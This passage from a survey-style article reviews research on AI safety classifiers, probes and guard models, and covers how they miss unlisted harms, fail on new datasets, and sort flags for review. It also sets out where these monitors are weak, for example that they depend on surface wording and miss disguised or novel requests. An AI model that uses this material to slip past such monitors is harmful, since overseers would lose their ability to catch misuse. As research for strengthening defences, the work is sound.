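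Part of the difference comes from language, because the test texts mix Chinese and English and some of these guards work mainly in English. Still, all the guards did badly on territorial misinformation, which looks like ordinary text and is harmful only under particular laws or policies. A test that removes "violence" from a list can't reproduce that difficulty, because almost any language model treats violence as harmful even when the list omits it.

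### Finding categories in unlabelled text

Researchers can also look for new categories across thousands of texts, rather than asking a guard to name one input at a time. Wu and colleagues had Mistral write a short label for the illicit activity in each post, then had a language model group the labels. When the prompt listed the known categories and allowed new ones, Mistral produced 197 distinct labels, which formed two new categories. Without the list, it produced 2,909 labels and eight new categories, including usury, illegal immigration and software piracy. Including the known categories in the prompt therefore seems to make a model less likely to find new ones, even when the prompt explicitly allows them.

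These categories were new only in the sense that the researchers' taxonomy didn't include them. Usury is an ancient offence, and the word for it already appears in the general text used to train language models. The prompt also told the model that each text promoted something illicit, so the method doesn't determine whether an unfamiliar activity is harmful.

Wu and colleagues also tried ordinary clustering, which groups texts by the similarity of their embeddings. It put hacking, counterfeiting and fraud in one cluster and surrogacy, gambling and pornography in another. An operator could not tell from such broad clusters that gambling was missing. Clustering may work better on a narrower set of texts. Ming and colleagues, for example, group only the messages that lie far from their guard's training data and ask people to judge each group.

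*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) clusters posts that Bluesky had already labelled, one label at a time. This can reveal distinct kinds of harm within a broad label, which a moderation team could then define separately. It can't find a harm that Bluesky's service never labels. The share of posts that fitted no cluster also varied widely between labels.

Other projects look for hazards outside the traffic that a guard sees. *BraveGuard* (2026), designed for AI agents that operate computers, searches papers and reports for new threats. It records the kind of risk, the method of attack and the way the agent fails, then uses what it finds to choose further search terms. The researchers turn the threats into tasks, run an agent on them, and train a guard on the results. This method could have caught code interpreter abuse soon after someone first wrote about it, but not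 before.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) builds a hierarchy of AI harms from social media posts in which people describe them, without using an existing taxonomy. It merges themes from the posts into about 43,000 concepts and organises these into categories, each with a definition covering its cause, effects and boundaries with neighbouring categories. People can complain about a harm before any developer has a name for it. But someone who gets useful advice on running an illegal gambling site has no reason to complain, so this method would probably miss such requests.

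## How harm classifiers lose accuracy when the data change

Classifiers also miss harms that are on their lists. A model trained to recognise violence in one collection of chatbot questions may miss the same requests when they come from another source, take another form or arrive a year later. In Islam and Surdeanu's experiment with removed topics, the guard model still caught every violent prompt, but those prompts came from the same collection as its training data. Results are often much worse when the test prompts come from a different collection, even if the type of harm is the same.

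Much of the loss in accuracy comes from how developers assemble training data. They often take harmful texts from collections written to test AI systems, and harmless ones from ordinary instructions, emails or conversations. These collections differ in vocabulary, length and format as well as in harmfulness, and any difference that identifies the collection also predicts the label. If all the emails in the training data are harmless, a classifier can learn to pass every email, including those that contain threats.

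### Probes that fail on a new collection

A probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. Probes are attractive as monitors because they add almost no computation when the model has to process the message anyway.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven language models. For each probe, they combined a collection of harmful prompts with a collection of harmless ones, recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, and fitted a support vector machine to separate the two groups. They tested the probes on held-out prompts from the same collections and on three collections not used in training. The table gives the percentage of prompts that four of the probes labelled correctly. The harmful training prompts came from BeaverTails and the harmless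 ones from Alpaca.

| Language model | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.6 | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |

The probes missed most of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, and using larger models did not help. They did even worse when the harmful training prompts came from another collection, ForbiddenQuestions. With that training data, the probe on Gemma 3 27B caught none of the HarmBench prompts and 1.2% of the AdvBench prompts.

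The form of the prompts may explain part of this. BeaverTails and ForbiddenQuestions consist mainly of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench contain many commands. A probe could therefore have learned to treat questions as harmful and commands as harmless. That can't be the whole explanation, because Dolly also has many questions and the probes classified about 85% of its prompts as harmless.

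### What word counts can do

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the activations contributed anything. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on the same collections, using only counts of single words, word pairs or word triples. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, and most combinations exceeded 95%. These classifiers do not represent what a prompt means, so high accuracy on these collections is poor evidence that a probe does.

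A small example shows how naive Bayes can succeed on such data and fail elsewhere. Suppose the harmful training texts are mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly commands, with these invented word frequencies:

| Word | Share of words in harmful texts | Share of words in harmless texts | Effect on the harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| how | 4% | 0.5% | log 8 = +2.1 |
| write | 0.2% | 2% | log 0.1 = −2.3 |
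| threatening | 0.02% | 0.005% | log 4 = +1.4 |

If all other words are equally common in both groups and the priors are equal, "How do I ripen a pear?" scores +2.1 and the classifier flags it. "Write a threatening letter to my neighbour" scores −0.9 and passes, because "write" lowers the score more than "threatening" raises it.

Naive Bayes is a generative classifier, but that doesn't protect it here because it models only word counts. A class-conditional language model also models word order and context, but it would learn just as readily that harmful texts tend to start with "How". Generative classifiers had better worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, but those comments all came from one collection, so the result doesn't establish whether such classifiers stay accurate when the data change.

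Wang and colleagues report the naive Bayes scores only for the collections used in training, so it is unclear whether naive Bayes fails on HarmBench as badly as the probes do. Similar scores also don't prove that the probes rely on the same words as naive Bayes.

### Harmless text in a harmful form

Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence by having GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts while keeping the grammar and length. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. A probe that recognised harm should not flag these prompts, but probes trained on the original versions flagged between 63% and 92% of them.

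GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions so that they no longer followed the pattern of the originals. The probes now labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly, which suggests that the phrasing had triggered the false alarms. But a probe that labels anything unlike its harmful training examples as harmless would also do well on the reworded text, so the result doesn't show that the probes responded to its meaning. Some of the prompts may also have been nonsense, because the instructions for the first rewriting step called for similar-sounding replacements and gave "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money".

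Individual words also affected accuracy. The false-alarm rate was between 40% and 80% on XSTest's harmless questions, which contain alarming words. One such question is how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program.

Changing the probe's design made little difference. Probes using activations from the first, middle and last layers all did poorly on AdvBench. Logistic regression and a small neural network flagged harmless rewritten prompts about as often as the support vector machine did. Probes did about as badly on models without safety fine-tuning as on models with it.

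When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. This fits the strong results of general models in BELLS, and it suggests that the models hold information about harm that the probes do not use. However, the test was easier than it looks, because these well-known public collections may have been in the models' training data and the researchers did not ask about the rewritten prompts or XSTest.

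### A probe for each kind of harm

Narrower probes also lose accuracy. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes for specific harms such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, each using ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones from Alpaca. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes averaged 90% accuracy on their own test data.

The team then combined them into one detector that took the highest of the 55 scores, and tested it on 100 HarmBench prompts and 100 school maths problems. Average accuracy across the model's layers was 65%. The detector labelled most maths problems safe, and its errors were mainly harmful prompts that it missed when using the earliest and latest layers. On Qwen2 7B, it labelled far too many HarmBench prompts safe.

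Some of the words with the highest scores had no obvious connection with harm. The weapons probe gave "the" a score of 0.94, and the probe for employment scams gave "priority" 0.98. With only 20 training prompts per probe, such accidental associations are hard to avoid.

The probes were also nearly identical to one another. In all but one layer of the Llama model, a single direction in activation space accounted for at least 95% of their weights, measured by squared size. Shah and colleagues see this as evidence that the model represents many kinds of harm in a similar way. If so, the probes might also detect new hazards such as gambling, which might share the direction. But every probe used Alpaca for its harmless prompts, so the common direction could partly reflect the difference between Alpaca and the harmful collection. Adjusting the model's activations along this direction cut the success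 rate of one automated jailbreak from 94% to 50%, which is some evidence that the direction reflects more than that difference.

### Training on many collections

A classifier trained on one dataset may learn the wrong clues. Training it on a mixture of datasets should help, because a clue that works for one may fail for another. Fomin (2026) tested this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Two of the datasets were so alike that Fomin merged them for the main test, leaving 17. Six of these contained only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six both.

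Standard cross-validation splits all the data at random, so the training and test sets both include examples from every dataset. Fomin compared this with training a probe on 16 datasets and testing it on the 17th, leaving out each dataset in turn. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was 8 to 16.5 points (hundredths of AUROC). Part of the drop may be an artefact, because the lower AUROC combines scores from 17 separately trained probes whose scales can differ. But accuracy, which doesn't require combining the probes' scores, also fell on all six datasets with official test sets, by 1 to 25 points.

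Varied training data seems to help. After training on the 16 other datasets, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 43% of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and 65% when it used activations from a different token. In Wang and colleagues' test, a classifier trained on BeaverTails and Alpaca caught 29%. The comparison is only rough because the two studies used different classifiers and decision thresholds. Even with the better version of the probe, an operator would miss more than a third of the requests.

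To look for shortcuts, Fomin broke the activations into features meant to be easier to interpret and measured each feature's retention, which is its weight with a dataset left out divided by its weight with all the data. A feature whose weight fell from 0.8 to 0.1 without the Enron emails would have a retention of 0.125. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features lost much of their weight or changed sign. A separate classifier identified the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

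These results show that the probes gave weight to shortcuts, but not that the shortcuts caused the whole loss. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that the earlier study found that these features did not causally account for the gap. Giving more weight to difficult examples, balancing the classes and removing the directions that identified the datasets are standard repairs, but none closed the gap. Even so, at the same false-alarm rate, the probes caught more attacks hidden in emails and other outside data than Llama Guard and Prompt Guard 2 did.

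David and Fomin had more success by adding a short instruction after the user's message to classify that message as malicious or benign. The probe reads the model's activations at the end of the instruction, and the system then discards the instruction so that it doesn't affect the reply.

They tested this on nine datasets containing malicious prompts, leaving out each one in turn. The instruction raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5 9B, whose score was already close to the maximum. An unrelated sentence about the ocean did not change Llama's score but raised Gemma's by 1.3 points, so part of Gemma's gain came from adding text of any kind.

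Asking the model to sort messages into classes called A and B worked about as well as naming the classes malicious and benign. David and Fomin therefore don't claim that the probe now detects harm itself. Using the real names did help at a very low false-alarm rate, which a service that blocks messages needs. The largest improvement came in a separate test on Gemma, which measured whether a direction learned from some sources could identify malicious prompts from another. The AUROC in that test rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

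### Confident mistakes

Classifiers that need little computation can make the problem worse, because they may give wrong answers with high confidence. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers that run on ordinary processors with neural models that need graphics chips. The classifiers that run on ordinary processors used TF-IDF, which counts words or character sequences and gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection. One of these classifiers, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees.

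With nine sources mixed at random, LightGBM reached an F1 of 0.968, almost the same as a fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B at 0.974. When the models were trained on four sources and tested on the other five, LightGBM fell to 0.412 and Gemma to 0.795. If the words that reveal an attack never appeared in training, TF-IDF gives them almost no weight, so the classifier must rely on ordinary words and tends to label the attack benign. Similarly, a classifier with four hazard heads, none of them for gambling, passes a gambling request.

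Majhi and colleagues planned a pipeline in which a lightweight classifier handles clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a neural model. The lightweight classifier confidently labelled at most 1,910 of the 3,196 unfamiliar attacks benign, or 60%, so these never reached the neural model. Majhi and colleagues report 2,307, or 72.2%, but that count includes 397 attacks that the neural model caught, so the lightweight classifier must have been uncertain about them.

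The test set makes the neural models hard to judge because it has 3,196 malicious prompts and only 100 harmless ones. A program that always answers "malicious" gets an F1 of 0.985. The paper's preferred neural model, a small language model called Mamba, has a precision of 98.7% and a recall of 97.5%. That works out to about 41 false alarms on the 100 harmless prompts, and an appendix reports 42.

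| Detector | F1 | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "malicious" | 0.985 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.984 | 100% | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.981 | 97.5% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.795 | 66.5% | about 21% |
| LightGBM | 0.412 | 26.0% | about 3% |

On a service where 5% of messages are harmful, Mamba at these rates would flag 49 of the 50 harmful messages in every 1,000 and 399 of the 950 harmless ones, so only about one flag in nine would be correct. The real false-alarm rate would probably be lower, because the 100 harmless prompts, taken from JailbreakBench, were chosen to resemble harmful requests in subject.

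When the researchers trained Gemma on a mixture of all nine sources, its F1 on the five test sources rose from 0.795 to 0.997. This gain may not mean that wider training can repair the loss, because the mixture was a random 70% of a collection that included those five sources, so Gemma had probably trained on most of the test prompts. Mamba may have had the same advantage, since the paper uses a single trained version of it for every test.

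### New prompts for ten guard models

Benchmark contamination occurs when test examples, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. Developers of guard models often train on public safety collections, and outsiders can rarely check which ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones to look for signs of contamination.

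Qwen3Guard 8B fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, a guard model from IBM, fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young describes it as the best at generalising. But it was barely better than guessing on the public prompts, so it had little accuracy to lose. In 11% of its responses, it wrote an ordinary chatbot answer instead of a verdict.

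The two sets also differ in their proportions of harmful and harmless prompts, which affects every score. The public set has 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set has 135 harmful and only 10 harmless. A guard that passes nearly everything will therefore score much higher on the public set, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. Young's totals are enough to calculate those shares, apart from a small uncertainty about how many of the ten harmless prompts each guard passed.

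| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

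The three strongest guards did get worse at classifying prompts. But Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the smaller share of harmless prompts, since it caught about one harmful prompt in five in both sets.

Contamination could explain the collapse of the stronger guards, but the new prompts also tested disguised intent and harms that the guards' policies don't list, as well as unfamiliar wording. Young wrote the prompts to look legitimate, often as business or research questions, and labelled them harmful because of the intent behind them. One asks a company what processes it has for detecting subtle damage to its machinery. Another asks for a refund after the deadline because the customer's grandmother has died. A guard that allows these requests may be applying its own policy correctly, because it has no rule about refunds and the text doesn't reveal the sender's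 intent.

Young acknowledges that the data can't prove contamination. A better test would use new prompts that match the public ones in style, subject and difficulty. A guard that had memorised the public prompts would do worse on the new ones, but one that had only learned their style would do about as well on both.

### Drift over time

Even when the data come from the same source, a classifier can become outdated as people change what they write. Providers rarely publish evidence of this from their own services because user messages are private. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) instead reconstructs ten months of traffic from 2023. It combines 19,650 dated harmless queries with 3,900 jailbreaks, some sampled from archived copies of a website where users voted on which ones worked. More popular jailbreaks appear more often in the data, as they presumably did in real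 use.

A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues then retrained it every week on its own predictions, treating them as correct. With thresholds set to flag 0.1% of harmless queries, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. This weekly retraining worked as well as having people label all the earlier data before each update.

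Self-training works when each week's jailbreaks resemble those of the week before, so that the detector labels most of them correctly and learns their new features. It would probably fail on the gambling request. If the detector confidently labeled the first such requests safe, it would add them to its training data as safe examples, and each update would reinforce the mistake. Piet and colleagues also acknowledge that self-training fails on completely new attacks.

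Their second method needs no training data. It takes a suspected jailbreak, combines it with questions already known to be harmful, and checks whether a language model now answers them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the self-trained detector, but it caught some new kinds that the detector missed. The method identifies a jailbreak by its effect, so unfamiliar wording matters less. It can't detect a harmful request that uses no jailbreak, such as a polite question about running a gambling site.

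*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of probes that detect attempts to misuse Google's deployed Gemini models for cyberattacks, concludes that changes in the data remain difficult both for probes and for language models used as classifiers. It also finds that probes usefully complement separate classifiers. Many of its results have error bars too wide to show which probe design is best.

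## Turning a novelty score into a decision

A novelty detector scores how unfamiliar a request is, and the operator must decide what to do with that score. Blocking everything above a threshold is rarely sensible, because people send chatbots a huge variety of harmless requests, including questions about a game released that morning and requests for speeches by Roman fire chiefs. Novel hazards are much rarer, so even a good detector flags far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

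### Most flags are false alarms

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are novel and harmful and the rest are safe. A detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. It therefore flags 950 harmful requests and 19,980 safe ones, and only 4.5% of its flags are correct. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

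share of flags that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and safe requests, 98% of the same detector's flags would be correct. The difference is due entirely to the service receiving 999 safe requests for every harmful one. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or one safe request in 1,050.

Published detectors fall far short of that. For T3, the detector that learns only from safe text, Ganguly and colleagues report an FPR@95 of 45.4% on JailbreakBench, a set of adversarial prompts. This would normally mean that T3 flags nearly half of all safe requests, but its published figures probably give the share of harmful prompts missed at a 5% false-alarm rate. The table shows both readings.

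| Detector | Harmful requests caught | Safe requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 2% false alarms | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| T3, figure taken at face value | 950 | 453,546 | 0.2% |
| T3, figure read as missed harmful prompts | 546 | 49,950 | 1.1% |

Whether a low share of correct flags matters depends on the cost of each mistake. *Safety-Flag* weighs the two kinds of error with a formula for the average cost per request:

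R = (1 − π) · (false-alarm rate) + π · λ · (miss rate)

Here λ is how many times worse it is to miss a harmful request than to flag a safe one. With the first detector in the table, blocking every flagged request is better than blocking none only if λ is above 19,980 / 950, or about 21. Most people would put λ far above 21 for help with a biological weapon, but an operator might not for a question about taking deposits on a gambling site.

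### Five responses to a flag

Operators can accept more false alarms when they use a milder response than blocking. The limits in the table are rough estimates for the service above.

| Response | What happens to a safe request flagged by mistake | False alarms the operator can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Block it | The user gets no answer | About 0.1%, unless the harm is severe |
| Answer with a weaker model | The user gets a less capable answer | A few per cent |
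| Ask a stronger model to judge it | The user waits slightly longer | Several per cent, limited by computing cost |
| Send it to a person | The user may wait, and a stranger reads the message | About 0.5% with ten reviewers, at a minute per request |
| Log it for later study | Nothing, apart from the loss of privacy | Many per cent, but the harmful requests get through too |

A second model can remove most of the false alarms. If GPT-4 checked the 20,930 flagged requests and did as well as in BELLS (87% of harmful prompts caught, 1.5% of harmless ones flagged), it would flag about 827 harmful requests and 300 safe ones, so 73% of its flags would be correct. The service would run GPT-4 on only 2% of its traffic.

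That estimate is optimistic, because safe requests that one detector flags as unusual may also be hard for another model to classify. If the second model had the 14.2% false-alarm rate of the median general model on BELLS-O's harmless jailbreak-style requests, about 2,840 safe requests would remain flagged, and only 23% of the flags would be correct. That is too many mistakes for automatic blocking, but few enough flags for people to check. At a minute each, the original 20,930 flags would take 44 reviewers working an eight-hour day, while the roughly 3,660 left after the second model would take eight.

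### Answering with a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to send flagged requests to a weaker model. Separate classifiers checked requests for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, accepting that they would flag some harmless requests. More than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the older model.

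These classifiers detect listed subjects, so they don't show that novelty detection works. But a filter that redirects most biology questions can catch an unforeseen biological hazard, because it doesn't have to identify which questions are dangerous. It does nothing about unforeseen hazards in other subjects. Redirecting questions to a weaker model also helps only when the harm depends on advanced ability. Opus 4.8 may be much less useful than Fable 5 for a cyberattack, but almost any chatbot can explain how to get a blocked gambling site back online.

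A false alarm can affect more than one answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a conversation that is switched to an older model stays there until the user switches back, and the same safeguards may then flag the original request again. The checks also cover files, search results and saved memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

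At launch, Anthropic also had some safeguards that users could not see. Willison (2026) quotes the company explaining that hidden safeguards could target requests more narrowly and cause very few false alarms, then admitting two days after launch that this was "the wrong tradeoff". Users who don't know that a weaker model has answered can't report the mistake, and such reports are one way a company can find its false alarms.

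False alarms fell over the following months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% drop in false alarms for cybersecurity, but part of this came from a policy change that allowed people to use the model to find software vulnerabilities. An operator can reduce false alarms by prohibiting less as well as by building a better classifier.

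Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to defend against novel attacks, including those spread over many requests. This applies the "log for later study" response to all requests rather than only to unusual ones.

### Choosing what people review

People can review only a small share of traffic, so the order in which they see requests matters. A common approach is to send them the requests the classifier is least confident about. *Safety-Flag* tested this with six general language models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Each model chose whether to flag each item, and the probability it gave its choice served as its confidence.

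The models' confidence (94%) was much higher than their accuracy (74%), but for review it matters more whether their confidence was lower on the answers they got wrong. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers when a model handles every item, and when it handles only the items it is most confident about and people handle the rest.

| Model | Handles everything | Handles the most confident 80% | Handles the most confident 50% |
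|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.6 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3 | 12.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.5 | 13.7 | 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.5 | 20.9 | 12.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2 | 29.0 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4 | 43.3 | 33.2 |
| Average | 25.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 |

On average, the models were wrong on about 26% of all items. When they sent the half they were least confident about to people, their error rate on the other half was about 15%. They were wrong on about 37% of the items they sent, so confidence was a useful guide to where the mistakes were.

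The benchmark used no human reviewers. It removed the low-confidence items and measured the errors on the rest, so it doesn't test whether people would have judged the removed items correctly. Reviewing half of all messages is impossible for a large service, and removing a fifth reduced the average error rate by only 5 points. The six models are small and old by late-2026 standards, and the best of them benefited much more than the worst in relative terms.

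Overconfidence is easy to correct. Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a constant, chosen on labelled examples so that confidence matches accuracy. Dividing by 5, for example, lowers the confidence of a two-way decision from 98.6% to 70%. In *Safety-Flag*, temperature scaling reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. But it applies the same rule to every item, so their ranking doesn't change and the same items go to review.

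Reviewing the least confident classifications first is a serious problem for novel hazards. The five-label classifier gives "safe" a probability of 98.6% for the gambling request, which would put the request near the back of the review queue, behind thousands of borderline insults. Low confidence identifies difficult cases within the known categories. To find unlisted hazards, an operator needs a separate novelty score and some review time reserved for the inputs it flags.

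### Sangfor's loop from live traffic to a new guard

Reviewers can judge a group of similar messages much faster than the same messages scattered through a queue. The security company Sangfor uses this in a system that Ming and colleagues call SESG, short for self-evolving safety guardrails. It runs behind a small guard model with 1.7 billion parameters and handles new jailbreak techniques as well as new kinds of harm. For a new kind of harm, it works like this:

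1. The software computes an embedding of each conversation, finds the ten most similar training examples and averages their cosine distances from the conversation, where 0 means pointing in the same direction.
2. The software calculates the same score for every training example, leaving that example out of its own neighbours. The 99th percentile of these scores becomes the threshold, and the system keeps any conversation that scores above it.
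3. It groups the conversations it has kept into clusters and passes on only those with at least 30 members.
4. Sangfor's security staff decide whether a cluster is a new harm, harmless drift (such as questions about a new game) or noise.
5. For a new harm, they write a description of what counts and what doesn't. For gambling, coaching someone to bet counts, but discussing gambling as a social problem doesn't.
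6. Several large language models write about 4,000 training examples from the description and the sample conversations. Half are harmful, and half are harmless texts on the same subject.
7. Another stage checks the labels, then runs the current guard eight times on each example. It keeps every example that the guard ever gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easy ones.
8. The system retrains the guard from its base model on the new examples and everything it kept from earlier rounds. It deploys the result if F1 on the new harm is at least 95 and F1 on earlier threats has fallen by no more than 5 points.

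The threshold in step 2 guarantees many false alarms. If ordinary traffic resembled the training data, about 1% of it would score above the 99th percentile, which is 10,000 requests a day on a service that receives a million. Clustering makes this manageable, because staff make one decision for 30 similar conversations and none for isolated ones. But they never see a hazard that appears in only five conversations. After each round, the system recalculates the threshold with the new examples included, so a harm that the guard has learned no longer scores as novel.

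After retraining, the detection rate on gambling rose from 43% to 99%, and false alarms fell from 18% to 1.5%. The retrained model also kept its general accuracy, as its F1 on six public benchmarks had changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points after six rounds.

The old guard's scores probably exaggerate the improvement, because Sangfor built the test sets mainly from harmful requests the guard had missed and safe ones it had wrongly flagged. Successive versions' scores on gambling are more informative about unforeseen hazards.

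| Version | Newly added threat | F1 on gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 52.4 |
| 1 | Requests in classical Chinese | 58.1 |
| 2 | Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 55.5 |
| 3 | Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 60.0 |
| 4 | Gambling | 98.6 |
| 5 | Role-play jailbreaks | 99.0 |
| 6 | Requests in mathematical notation | 98.2 |

Training on three other new threats raised the gambling score by less than 8 points, but training on gambling itself raised it by almost 39. The guard kept what it learned but did not become much better at recognising harms it had not been trained on.

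It is also unclear how much the distance score contributed to this. Ming and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rate for it. They say that customers find most such gaps, and give the example of a bank that noticed gambling requests getting past the guard. The experiments therefore show that the system can quickly repair a known gap, but not that the score would have found the gambling requests without the bank.

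From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, where the models that write the examples are weak. Ming and colleagues keep the human decision in step 4 because it makes the system harder to poison. Without it, someone could mistrain the guard by sending hundreds of similar messages.

### AdaptiveGuard's updates

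In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), working with the toll-road company Transurban, tried a much lighter kind of update. Their guard is a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained to label short prompts safe or unsafe. During training, a second loss pushed 17,176 jailbreak prompts towards high energy and ordinary prompts towards low energy, as Liu and colleagues had done with images. In use, the guard measures the Mahalanobis distance from a new prompt to the centres of the safe and unsafe groups. If the smaller distance exceeds the 99th percentile for the training data, the guard treats the prompt as unfamiliar.

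The team tested this on 1,050 harmful prompts disguised with ten jailbreak techniques and 954 plain English prompts, some safe and some unsafe. The detector found 95.5% of the disguised prompts, and 96.8% of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged about 33 plain prompts, or 3.5% of them. At these rates, only 2.7% of flags would be correct on the service with a million requests a day.

The real figure could be worse, because the test includes no unusual but harmless inputs. Some of the disguises translate a request into Zulu or encode it in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. A detector could do very well on this test by flagging anything that isn't plain English, including harmless questions in Zulu.

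When the detector flags a prompt, AdaptiveGuard updates itself with LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. To simulate this, Yang and colleagues gave the guard up to about 50 examples of each attack, one at a time, and tested it on 50 others. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two examples, although some attacks took as many as 38. Llama Guard, updated the same way, needed a median of four. Each update took 0.6 seconds.

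Every example in this simulation was an attack that the detector had correctly identified, so the guard could learn to label them all unsafe. In real use, at 0.1% prevalence, about 36 of every 37 flagged prompts would be safe. If the guard learned to label all of those unsafe too, it would learn to block Zulu prompts. The flagged prompts therefore need to be labeled before the guard learns from them, and the two-example figure doesn't include that work.

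AdaptiveGuard's F1 on the 954 plain prompts changed by no more than 0.4 points during the updates and was about 85% after them. Retraining all the model's weights instead of using LoRA caught every attack but left F1 at 80%. Full retraining may have produced a guard that blocks almost everything, since 640 of the 954 prompts are unsafe and a guard that called every prompt unsafe would score 80.3% if F1 treats unsafe as the positive class.

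The team also updated one guard on all ten attacks in sequence, and it caught 100% of each. But they tested it on each attack right after training on it, so the result doesn't show whether the guard still recognised the first attack after learning the tenth.

When Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats, its detector flagged no examples of either kind of misinformation. It flagged between 20% and 60% of the examples of the other four, including gambling. AdaptiveGuard probably has the usual weakness of features learned from safe and unsafe labels, which may not capture a text's topic. Sangfor's score uses a general embedding model, which may capture more about the topic, but the paper has no comparable test of how often that score flags the same examples.

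### Retraining or adding a definition

An operator whose guard model reads a policy can skip most of this process. Ming and colleagues don't measure how long a policy edit takes, but their breakdown of a Sangfor round allows a rough comparison.

| Step after someone notices the hazard | Retraining at Sangfor | Adding a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the hazard and describe it | About 2 hours | About 2 hours |
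| Generate examples | About 5 hours | None |
| Check and select them | About 3 hours | None |
| Train the guard | About 6 hours, or 14 with an extra corrective stage | None |
| Total | 16 to 24 hours | About 2 hours |

Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours, and its new system removed most of that delay with a policy edit. The description its staff write in the first two hours is close to a policy because it says what counts as helping with gambling and what doesn't. An operator could put that description into a policy-reading guard immediately and retrain a smaller, faster guard overnight. If 1,000 gambling requests arrived each day, the policy-reading guard would apply the description to about 580 of them before the retrained guard was ready.

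The definition would probably be less accurate than the retrained guard. In Wu and colleagues' study, for instance, Mistral caught fewer gambling advertisements when it had no gambling examples. Before enforcing a new definition, an operator can run it on a day's logged traffic and count how many ordinary questions about payments it would have blocked.

Neither total includes the time before anyone notices the hazard. At 1,000 gambling requests a day, 30 arrive in about 43 minutes. At five a day, a cluster of 30 takes six days to form even if the distance score flags every request, and the choice between retraining and writing a new definition makes no difference during that time.
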